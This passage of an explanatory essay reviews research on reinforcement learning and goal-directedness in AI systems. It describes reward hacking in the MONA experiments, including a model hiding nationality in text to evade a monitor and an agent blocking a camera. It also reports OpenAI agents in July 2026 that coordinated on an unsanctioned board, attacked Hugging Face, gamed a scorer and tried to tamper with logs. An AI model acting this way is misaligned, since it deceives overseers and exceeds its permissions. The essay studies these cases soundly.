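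This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than increase how often a model does what it could already do occasionally. The result can also depend heavily on the method, since a researcher who tried only the usual reward would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the puzzles. However, Sun and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained further after pretraining, and a puzzle language with very few commands is much simpler than scientific research.

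Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied where such abilities come from in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a limit on how much it could write. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time exceeded that limit.

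At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a". No such combinations appeared in the pretraining data or in the definition of the reward.

The model learned shortenings in pretraining, and reinforcement learning taught it to make these combinations, but only if the pretraining data included runs of several shortenings in a row. When the data contained a similar number of shortenings but they were scattered, the model did not learn to combine them reliably.

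Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first and then stopped helping. An attempt can succeed despite an invalid step, and a model trained to imitate it learns that step along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are common in failures.

A similar effect appeared in a larger language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. On four increasingly difficult sets of 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them, even within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that it had never needed in training, applying it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

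In both experiments, the starting model already knew the individual rules but lacked room to apply them one by one. Reinforcement learning taught it to work more concisely. If allowed to write more, the starting model might have solved more of the problems, so the results don't show that pretraining left it unable to solve them at any length. But this makes little difference to a user with a limited budget.

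### Tasks with many dependent steps

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act, see what happens and act again, which Yue and colleagues did not. They used questions that need two searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to find the director's name. Each version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

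The starting model solved 77 questions. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, and after imitating expert solutions to the same training problems it solved only 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do. But reinforcement learning gained the model five questions and lost it one. If each of those six changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is harder to attribute to chance, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that it solved.

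A task with two searches is still very short, and results from short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Suppose a model gets any given step right in 5% of attempts. If the task has one step, 50 attempts will usually include a success. If it has ten steps and the model must get them all right in the same attempt, the chance of success per attempt is about one in 10 trillion. A model can therefore have all the skills a long task requires and still almost never complete it.

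If a checker approved each step before the model went on, the model would finish all ten steps about 45% of the time with 50 attempts per step. In research or construction, however, people often can't tell whether a step was right until much later. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) finds that agents' success drops sharply as tasks require more uses of tools. It proposes training a second model to compare possible next actions by how likely each is to lead to success. Like the chess classifier, the second model only makes estimates, and another part of the system acts on them.

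Developers mostly use reinforcement learning for such tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes long-horizon tool use as an open challenge and reinforcement learning as a primary method for teaching it. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), Cheng, Mishra and colleagues at the bank Capital One report a preliminary run in which an agent's average score on simulated retail tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.44 during training. The run shows that reinforcement learning helped the agent, but not whether the starting model could have done as well with more attempts or better sampling.

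Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the evidence as a whole. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached" by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, though it also discusses methods meant to overcome them. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how long and how carefully researchers train their models. In the study of the 29 problems, short training mostly improved the format of the answers, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the researchers ignored formatting.

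These experiments suggest that, on short problems with checkable answers, pretraining already gives present models much of the ability that reinforcement learning makes reliable, and that well-designed reinforcement learning can sometimes add more. They don't measure how much of the recent growth in METR's time horizons came from reinforcement learning, or test whether a base model with better sampling could do a task that takes a person days.

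Most of them also use a narrow kind of outcome. A reward for matching an answer key doesn't depend on what happens after someone uses the answer, so it is closer to the fixed data that consequence-invariance allows than to a reward for raising a company's profits. Developers might therefore be able to do some training for correctness without rewarding a model for changing the world, though Bengio's hypotheses suggest that even this could teach it to aim for the checker's approval.

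### Rewarding one step at a time

If long tasks do require reinforcement learning, developers can still limit how far ahead they reward a system for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way to do this in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that come later, so it can reinforce an early action that makes cheating possible afterwards. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, to encourage useful planning.

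Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests get a reward of 0.9 for correctness whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then gets 0.5 if the tests are thorough, because it fails half of them, and 1 if they are trivial, because it passes them all. Ordinary training credits the first step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with only the 0.9 in both cases.

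Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's small language model. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, which makes the experiment less like normal development.

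In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

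The third experiment used a simple simulated grid, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score twice, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers lengthened the agent's planning horizon, the agent tended to perform better but was also more likely to discover that it could block the camera.

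The measured reward lost by using MONA in these experiments came mainly from cheating, but on other tasks MONA could also reduce performance that doesn't depend on cheating. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so it would have been hard to produce by training with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still produce systems better than any human, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't have devised. But they don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct cheating in them.

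MONA also works only if the overseer judges a plan without seeing its results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model scored when it made the decision. The model being trained again learned to pass on nationality without the monitor noticing. Even an independent overseer can be wrong, and a model can still learn to flatter her or make a bad plan look good, so MONA does not meet the consequence-invariance requirement.

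Short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted system. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worried that such training could accidentally create long-term desires. A supporter of MONA agreed that this might happen, but objected to treating it as inevitable. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model could still pursue long-term schemes because of a character it acquired in some other way. If Bengio is right about imitation, pretraining is one possible source of such a character.

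MONA has a practical advantage over Karnofsky's tool AI, because it needs the overseer only during training. The city engineer wouldn't have to approve forty decisions a day while the pumping station was being built. But someone would first have to judge similar decisions well enough for the system to learn from them. Both of Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much less capable this kind of training would make a system on a project with thousands of steps.

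## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more

If developers rely on reinforcement learning to make systems more capable, each generation might also pursue goals more persistently than the last. This is hard to test. Suppose an AI system running a pumping station gives up when the pump supplier goes bankrupt. It may have lacked the skill to find another supplier, or it may have had the skill and not used it. Only the second would be a sign of weak goal pursuit, but a test that records only success or failure gives the same result for both. More skilled models will also do better on such a test even if they are no more persistent.

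### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when this helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

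In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The assumption that it wants cheese doesn't specify how good it is at getting it, so the method considers every level of success and keeps the one that predicts the mouse best, which here is 90%. At each level it assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve that success, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. It then compares the prediction with a coin toss:

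0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because knowing where the cheese is helps just as much in predicting the mouse's moves. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could give such avoidance a negative score instead.

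The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Twenty choices between two options allow up to 20 bits, so a long task can provide much more evidence of a goal than a short one. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, an optimal agent's score fell. More ways of behaving lead to a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

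Researchers have to choose which outcomes to measure. If they choose the system's own movements, Shah's twitching robot could get the maximum score, as could any system that always does the same thing in the same situation. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. But if researchers choose outcomes in the world and leave out the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

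This measure doesn't separate skill from pursuit. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might search hard for the cheese, go the right way 60% of the time and score only 0.03.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill. They first measure how well a model does each part of a task separately. From this they estimate how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the estimate with what it actually does:

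goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it any number of times, with a typical error of about 10% per measurement. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors there to simulate 10,000 towers it could have built with full use of its measuring ability. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16.5 cm. The real towers are then 1.5 cm taller than the random ones and the simulated towers are 2 cm taller, so the model's score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability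 allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on four such tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks from three to five. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

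The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test of whether models rebuilt a tower after the researchers made it collapse. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Long conversations can also make models perform worse, but the Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to organise the task themselves.

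More skilled models did not reliably score higher on goal-directedness. For example, two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the towers. This is evidence against a close link between ability and goal pursuit, but the sample is only eight models, all from before METR measured time horizons of many hours. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies, so they were hard to test systematically.

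The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring may have done so because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. A high score isn't necessarily a sign of danger, since a system that used all its skill to carry out the city's instructions and stopped when told to could score 1.

### Comparing actions with a model's own map

Even a system that uses its abilities fully can make mistakes if it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that picture from a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters, move through grids towards a goal square, one step at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to mazes, and the model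 tried each one ten times.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the system's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the system's behaviour seems to have depended on where the goal was rather than on incidental features of the layout.

In another version, the model had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. This is similar to Bales and colleagues' example of the system that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters, except that nobody had trained this model on these grids. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

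Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to recover the model's map by identifying the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The network was right about 70% of the time, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

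Some of that agreement may be coincidence, since an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map, at about 87% against 82.5%. In a preliminary experiment, altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the recovered map causes its behaviour.

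### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with the difficulty of saying what a goal is. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. It might or might not go if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow. The same behaviour fits all these goals, and a researcher has to choose one before calculating a goal-directedness score.

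Other systems in the environment make the problem harder. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, we would need to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves this, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. This experiment is weak evidence against the method of Arghal and colleagues, because they examined one model's activity while it worked on a known task.

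Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the researchers' model of it, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing how systems behave over time in realistic simulations.

Their argument still allows comparisons. If two models face the same obstacles and one gets past more of them, we have learned something about those models, even though different obstacles might have given a different result. METR's time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The argument is more serious when someone uses such a test to infer what a system wants, because another goal may fit the results equally well but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

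### Preferences that become more consistent

Another way to look for goals is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and made them answer "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would not appear to prefer either one.

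Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then assigned each outcome an average value and an amount of random variation, and found that these values predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent as models grow.

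The cycles are good evidence that the answers have an order, but goal-directedness requires more. The models only had to choose between descriptions, and a model that was good at imitating one consistent kind of person would also give consistent answers. By Shah's point about coherence, a consistent ranking doesn't establish that a system will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The format also makes it hard to see the preferential gaps that Thornley described. A model with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to choose one, and if it chooses each half the time, this looks the same as exact indifference.

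### Failures that become less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study what happens when models fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a system that is merely erratic should fail in different ways. To separate the two, they give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

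Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose the pumping station needs 10 pumps, and we ask three systems four times each how many to buy.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
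| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence, and it can rise even as a system improves. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the total error drops from 20 to 4, but the share due to variance rises from 20% to 75%. The system is more accurate and its answers vary less, but a larger share of its remaining error is random.

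The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about how an AI should behave. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each, and adapted the formula to multiple-choice answers and software tests. On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

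Hard questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this pattern. The researchers therefore divided each model's answers to the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many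 steps.

They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they say their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they don't think training rewarded the models for something different from what the tasks required. If training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that capable models will make mostly systematic errors.

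Variance can also come from goal pursuit. Suppose a system does its work honestly unless it notices a way to cheat, and it notices one in a third of its attempts. Its results will vary a lot between attempts, even though it always cheats for the same end.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings that preferences become more consistent and that failures become less consistent don't directly conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and averaged them over many repetitions, which removes much of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation, but only as a share of the error, and mostly on longer tasks. On short, easy questions, where the studies are most similar, both found that larger models were more consistent.

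A single model could easily show both patterns. Suppose it chooses the option it ranks higher 90% of the time. Over many repetitions, its preferences will look very orderly. But in a project with 20 such choices, it will choose the higher-ranked option all 20 times in only about 12% of attempts.

Neither result directly tests whether more capable systems pursue goals more. Preferences that are consistent when a system is asked about them may not guide its actions. The study of failures leaves out a model's successes, which are the subject of Soares's argument. If a model now finishes tasks it used to abandon, it has become more goal-directed by the behavioural definition, whatever its remaining failures look like. The growth in time horizons suggests this has happened on assigned tasks.

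Hägele and colleagues' result suggests that we may not be able to predict what a system will do over a long task from its preferences unless something corrects its random errors. They found that combining several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number combined. They doubted this would be practical for real-world agents, whose actions often can't be undone. But if many agents work on one problem and share what they learn, one may still find an error that another missed.

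### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on something nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skill, and during the test they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and published their report in August.

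According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days on coordinated research into how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs.

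OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, but the investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Any account of the motive is uncertain, partly because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

The group was clearly goal-directed by the behavioural definition, because it kept working towards the same result for days and looked for new methods when a cheat might be rejected. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that advanced AI will mostly fail by accident, but it fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly specified rewards. If a cheat can pass a scoring program, a system that aims to pass will make systematic errors. The message board may also have helped the agents correct each other's mistakes.

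It is less clear whether any of the agents had a goal that would outlast the test. The known facts fit the pursuit of a high score. Learning how the scoring program works and getting other agents to help are both instrumental goals for an agent that wants one. Soares's argument predicts this kind of persistence during a task, and the system that aims for an inspector's signature instead of a working pumping station would behave similarly. An agent could behave this way without caring about anything after the test.

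But an inclination to seek high scores could itself be a lasting goal. If training gave the agents a general tendency to aim for whatever a checker accepts, as Bengio suspects, they would bring it to every new task that has a checker. The 700 agents that behaved in a similar way don't count as 700 independent observations of such a tendency, because they could read each other's messages. A few may have proposed the plan and the others followed it. At least one agent decided not to take part after suspecting that another had uploaded malicious material.

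The goal could also have lasted only in the messages, not in any agent. An agent that joined late could read what the others had found and continue their work, much as one of Drexler's services could follow a plan that another had written. In that case, removing the board might have ended the project even if no agent's tendencies had changed.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving copies of the same agents similar tasks under different conditions. If the agents pursue only the current score, they should ignore the scoring program when nothing depends on it, and stop when the test ends. If they have a lasting tendency to seek scores, they should also do so in unrelated tasks that have a checker, even when working alone. If an agent continued the project with no score at stake and no messages to read, that would be evidence of a goal beyond scoring well.

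We also can't tell from the incident whether more capable systems are more inclined to behave this way, because weaker models may have had the same inclination without the skill to act on it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. To find a trend, researchers would need to know how often each model could have misbehaved and how often it did. METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

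## Whether automating research requires pursuing goals

OpenAI's agents spent days on coordinated research into a scoring program. This shows that AI can pursue goals persistently while doing research, but not that research requires it to. Research is a hard case for anyone who hopes to keep goals out of AI, because researchers can't know in advance what their work will involve. However, research consists of several kinds of work, some closer to prediction than others.

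### The steps of a research project

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why its new battery loses a third of its capacity within 200 charges. Someone had to choose this question over others, such as how to make the battery cheaper. A predictor could estimate how likely each question is to have a useful answer, but the laboratory has to decide which answers it wants.

Proposing hypotheses requires little pursuit of goals. A system that has learned from past work on batteries could suggest that a battery's electrodes are cracking or that the liquid between them is breaking down, and give each explanation a 50% probability.

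The next step is to design a test. The laboratory could look at the electrodes under a microscope, which would show cracks 90% of the time if cracking is the cause and 10% of the time if it isn't. Or it could charge the battery in a cold room, which would slow the loss 60% of the time if cracking is the cause and 80% of the time if the liquid is. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and an even choice between two hypotheses is one bit. On average, the microscope removes

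1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The same kind of calculation for the cold room gives about 0.03 bits. A few lines of code could therefore choose the microscope using only a predictor's estimates. The code would pursue a goal only in the sense that it ranks the tests on a list.

Running the test takes more than prediction, because somebody has to notice when a seal leaks, a sample gets contaminated or the microscope drifts out of focus, and then get back to the intended measurement. Interpreting the result is mostly prediction again. If the microscope shows cracks, the probability of cracking rises from 50% to 90%, unless someone realises that cutting the battery open may have caused the cracks. Finally, the laboratory has to decide whether to repeat the test, try a tougher electrode or drop the project.

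| Step | What prediction can supply | What someone has to steer | Over what span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Chances of success, likely uses | Which results to aim for | Years |
| Proposing hypotheses | Nearly everything | Very little | None |
| Designing a test | The likely results of each test | The balance of information, cost and risk | One experiment |
| Running and repairing it | Likely faults and remedies | The return to the intended measurement | Hours to weeks |
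| Interpreting results | New probabilities, other explanations | Very little | None |
| Deciding what comes next | The likely result of each option | Progress towards the project's purpose | Months to years |

The corrections researchers make many times a day serve short-term goals. Pursuing a long-term goal seems to require only occasional decisions, so a laboratory could leave the frequent corrections to machines and those decisions to people. This works only if the decisions really are occasional and people understand the research well enough to make them.

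### Why a research AI would have to direct its own learning

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, doubt both conditions. They consider AI that replaces human researchers on a very large project or makes them about 30 times faster. Their examples of such projects are curing cancer and the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce the atomic bomb.

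They begin with a version of Soares's argument and use the example of a cancer cure, as he did in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Nobody can give exact instructions for curing cancer, the way they could for baking a cake. We can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if it meets this condition:

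MI(actions; success | later state of the world) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells us about another, and ε is a small number. Once we know that the patient is cured and unharmed, learning what the AI did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A rule such as "never treat a patient without consent" doesn't meet the condition, because a healthy patient may or may not have consented. They accept that a research AI could follow such rules while pursuing its goal, so they don't claim that it must use any means necessary. But they expect training to give it the wrong goal or the wrong rules.

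The rest of the argument is about learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling for calculations too hard to do exactly. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals only after someone noticed that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to hold an electrode. In both cases the work depended on a skill or fact the researchers couldn't have started with. An AI doing comparable work would have to keep learning too, and somebody would have to decide what it learned.

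If people decide what the AI should learn, they need to understand both the research problem and what the AI can't yet do. This is slow, especially in a subject that is new to everyone, and the value of some skills becomes clear only in hindsight. People could ask the AI what it should learn next, but if they don't understand the problem well enough to judge its suggestions, the AI is still directing its own learning. Barnett and Gillen grant that a person could still stop it from learning something obviously harmful, and that human direction is safer and, for some tasks, fast enough. But they think it would slow hard science dramatically, so developers have to trade usefulness against safety.

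This argument is about speed, and many of its claims are explicitly about what current methods will probably produce, not about what is impossible. It also doesn't show that whatever does the learning must have goals. A predictor learns from new data, and the microscope calculation determined which fact to learn next, although someone had already listed the tests and worked out what they might show. A project in which nobody knows which tests to list is a harder case.

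### Eight minutes for four hours of work

In an appendix to their report, Barnett and Gillen examine whether it would help to keep each piece of AI work short. They describe an assistant that does the equivalent of four hours of human work almost instantly and then reports back. A researcher who works 12 hours a day and wants to produce 30 times as much would need the assistant to do 360 hours of work a day, in 90 pieces. That would leave the researcher eight minutes to understand each piece and assign the next, which Barnett and Gillen think is too little time to tell whether the assistant is steering the research in a different direction.

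The eight-minute figure depends on the assumed 30-fold speed-up. At a speed-up of *s*, the researcher has 240 ÷ *s* minutes for each four-hour piece, which is 24 minutes at ten times the speed and 80 minutes at three times. The argument is strong if a year of research has to be done in under two weeks, but much weaker if four months is acceptable.

Barnett and Gillen also object that short pieces of work depend on each other. An assistant may learn a technique in one piece that it needs in the next, or get a third of the way through a proof that would take a person 12 hours. If it forgets everything after each piece, they expect it to spend all its time catching up, as a new scientist on the Manhattan Project would have. If it remembers, it can plan over periods much longer than four hours.

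The comparison with a new scientist may exaggerate how much forgetting matters, because a language model can read hundreds of pages of notes far faster than a person can. People can also read those notes, unlike memories stored in a network's parameters. But notes convey facts better than skills. They can also convey a long-term plan, in which case the assistants may together act as one agent, like Drexler's services.

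### Chess, proofs and rockets

In the discussion of the report, a critic compared scientific research with chess. A chess program searches hard for good moves but doesn't resist being switched off, because nothing outside the game affects its choice. The critic thought developers could similarly train a system to produce good scientific ideas, judging the ideas by standards that don't depend on what anyone does with them. The system might design a fusion rocket from general principles, for example, and leave people to build it. The critic even expected such training to produce this kind of system normally, since working out how an answer will affect the future takes extra effort and earns no reward.

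Barnett and Gillen's side of the discussion accepted chess and formal proof as exceptions. Designers can specify exactly what counts as checkmate or a valid proof without mentioning the future of the world. They can't do this for a cancer cure, because they only know how to describe success by what happens to patients. Simulations also aren't accurate enough to show that a fusion rocket would fly, so the AI would need to arrange real tests. Scoring research for its scientific value doesn't avoid the problem. People judge that value partly by how useful they expect the research to be, so an AI has to think about people and their goals to score well.

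The critic conceded that an AI doing every part of science, including the experiments, would be dangerous in this way. The remaining disagreement was about an assistant that thinks up theories.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing what an answer is about with what training rewards. Whether a rocket would fly if somebody built it is a question about consequences, but a predictor could estimate the probability without ever having been rewarded for a successful flight. Consequence-invariance allows this. The estimate will be poor until people build and test something and record what happened. The project therefore needs real-world tests, but the predictor doesn't have to arrange them.

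### Explicit code around a predictor

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that a system without goals would lose to one that runs experiments and adapts as it goes. They propose that people, or code that people can read, would control when to search a database or start a simulation, and the predictor would only estimate probabilities.

They would let the system use a tool only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question. The tool's output gives the predictor more information but never serves as a reward, and new documents are sorted into facts and claims in the same way as the original data. If developers train a component to choose between tools, they must reward it for bringing the predictor closer to its target, not for anything that happens in the world afterwards. Since the data include records of earlier tool use, the predictor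 can also learn to forecast what a tool will return.

In the battery project, the code would get the probability of each result from the predictor, choose the microscope, have a technician or a robot use it, and give the predictor the images. Bengio and colleagues say that a full design of such a system is beyond the scope of their paper, and several parts of it are difficult.

Automated research has to repair experiments that fail, and nobody can write code in advance for every way that an experiment can go wrong. The code could instead use the predictor to estimate which of several remedies would most probably restore the measurement, then try that one. The result would be an agent of the same kind as the chess classifier combined with its rule for choosing moves, and people could read its goal. But if a trained component invents the remedies, its training determines whether goals enter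 at that step.

The standard for choosing tools also fits lookups and calculations better than physical experiments. Looking up a number or running a longer calculation can bring the predictor closer to the best estimate that its existing data support. A physical experiment produces new data, which changes the best estimate itself. It also uses up money and samples, and the appendix doesn't explain how the code should weigh their use.

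Research also involves the learning that Barnett and Gillen emphasise. An agent could try things in the laboratory and get better at whatever worked. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor this way would bring back the pressure to steer outcomes, which they want to exclude, and that their safety argument would no longer apply. The predictor would instead have to learn from records of the experiments, and nobody has measured how much slower that would be.

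### How well people can check the results

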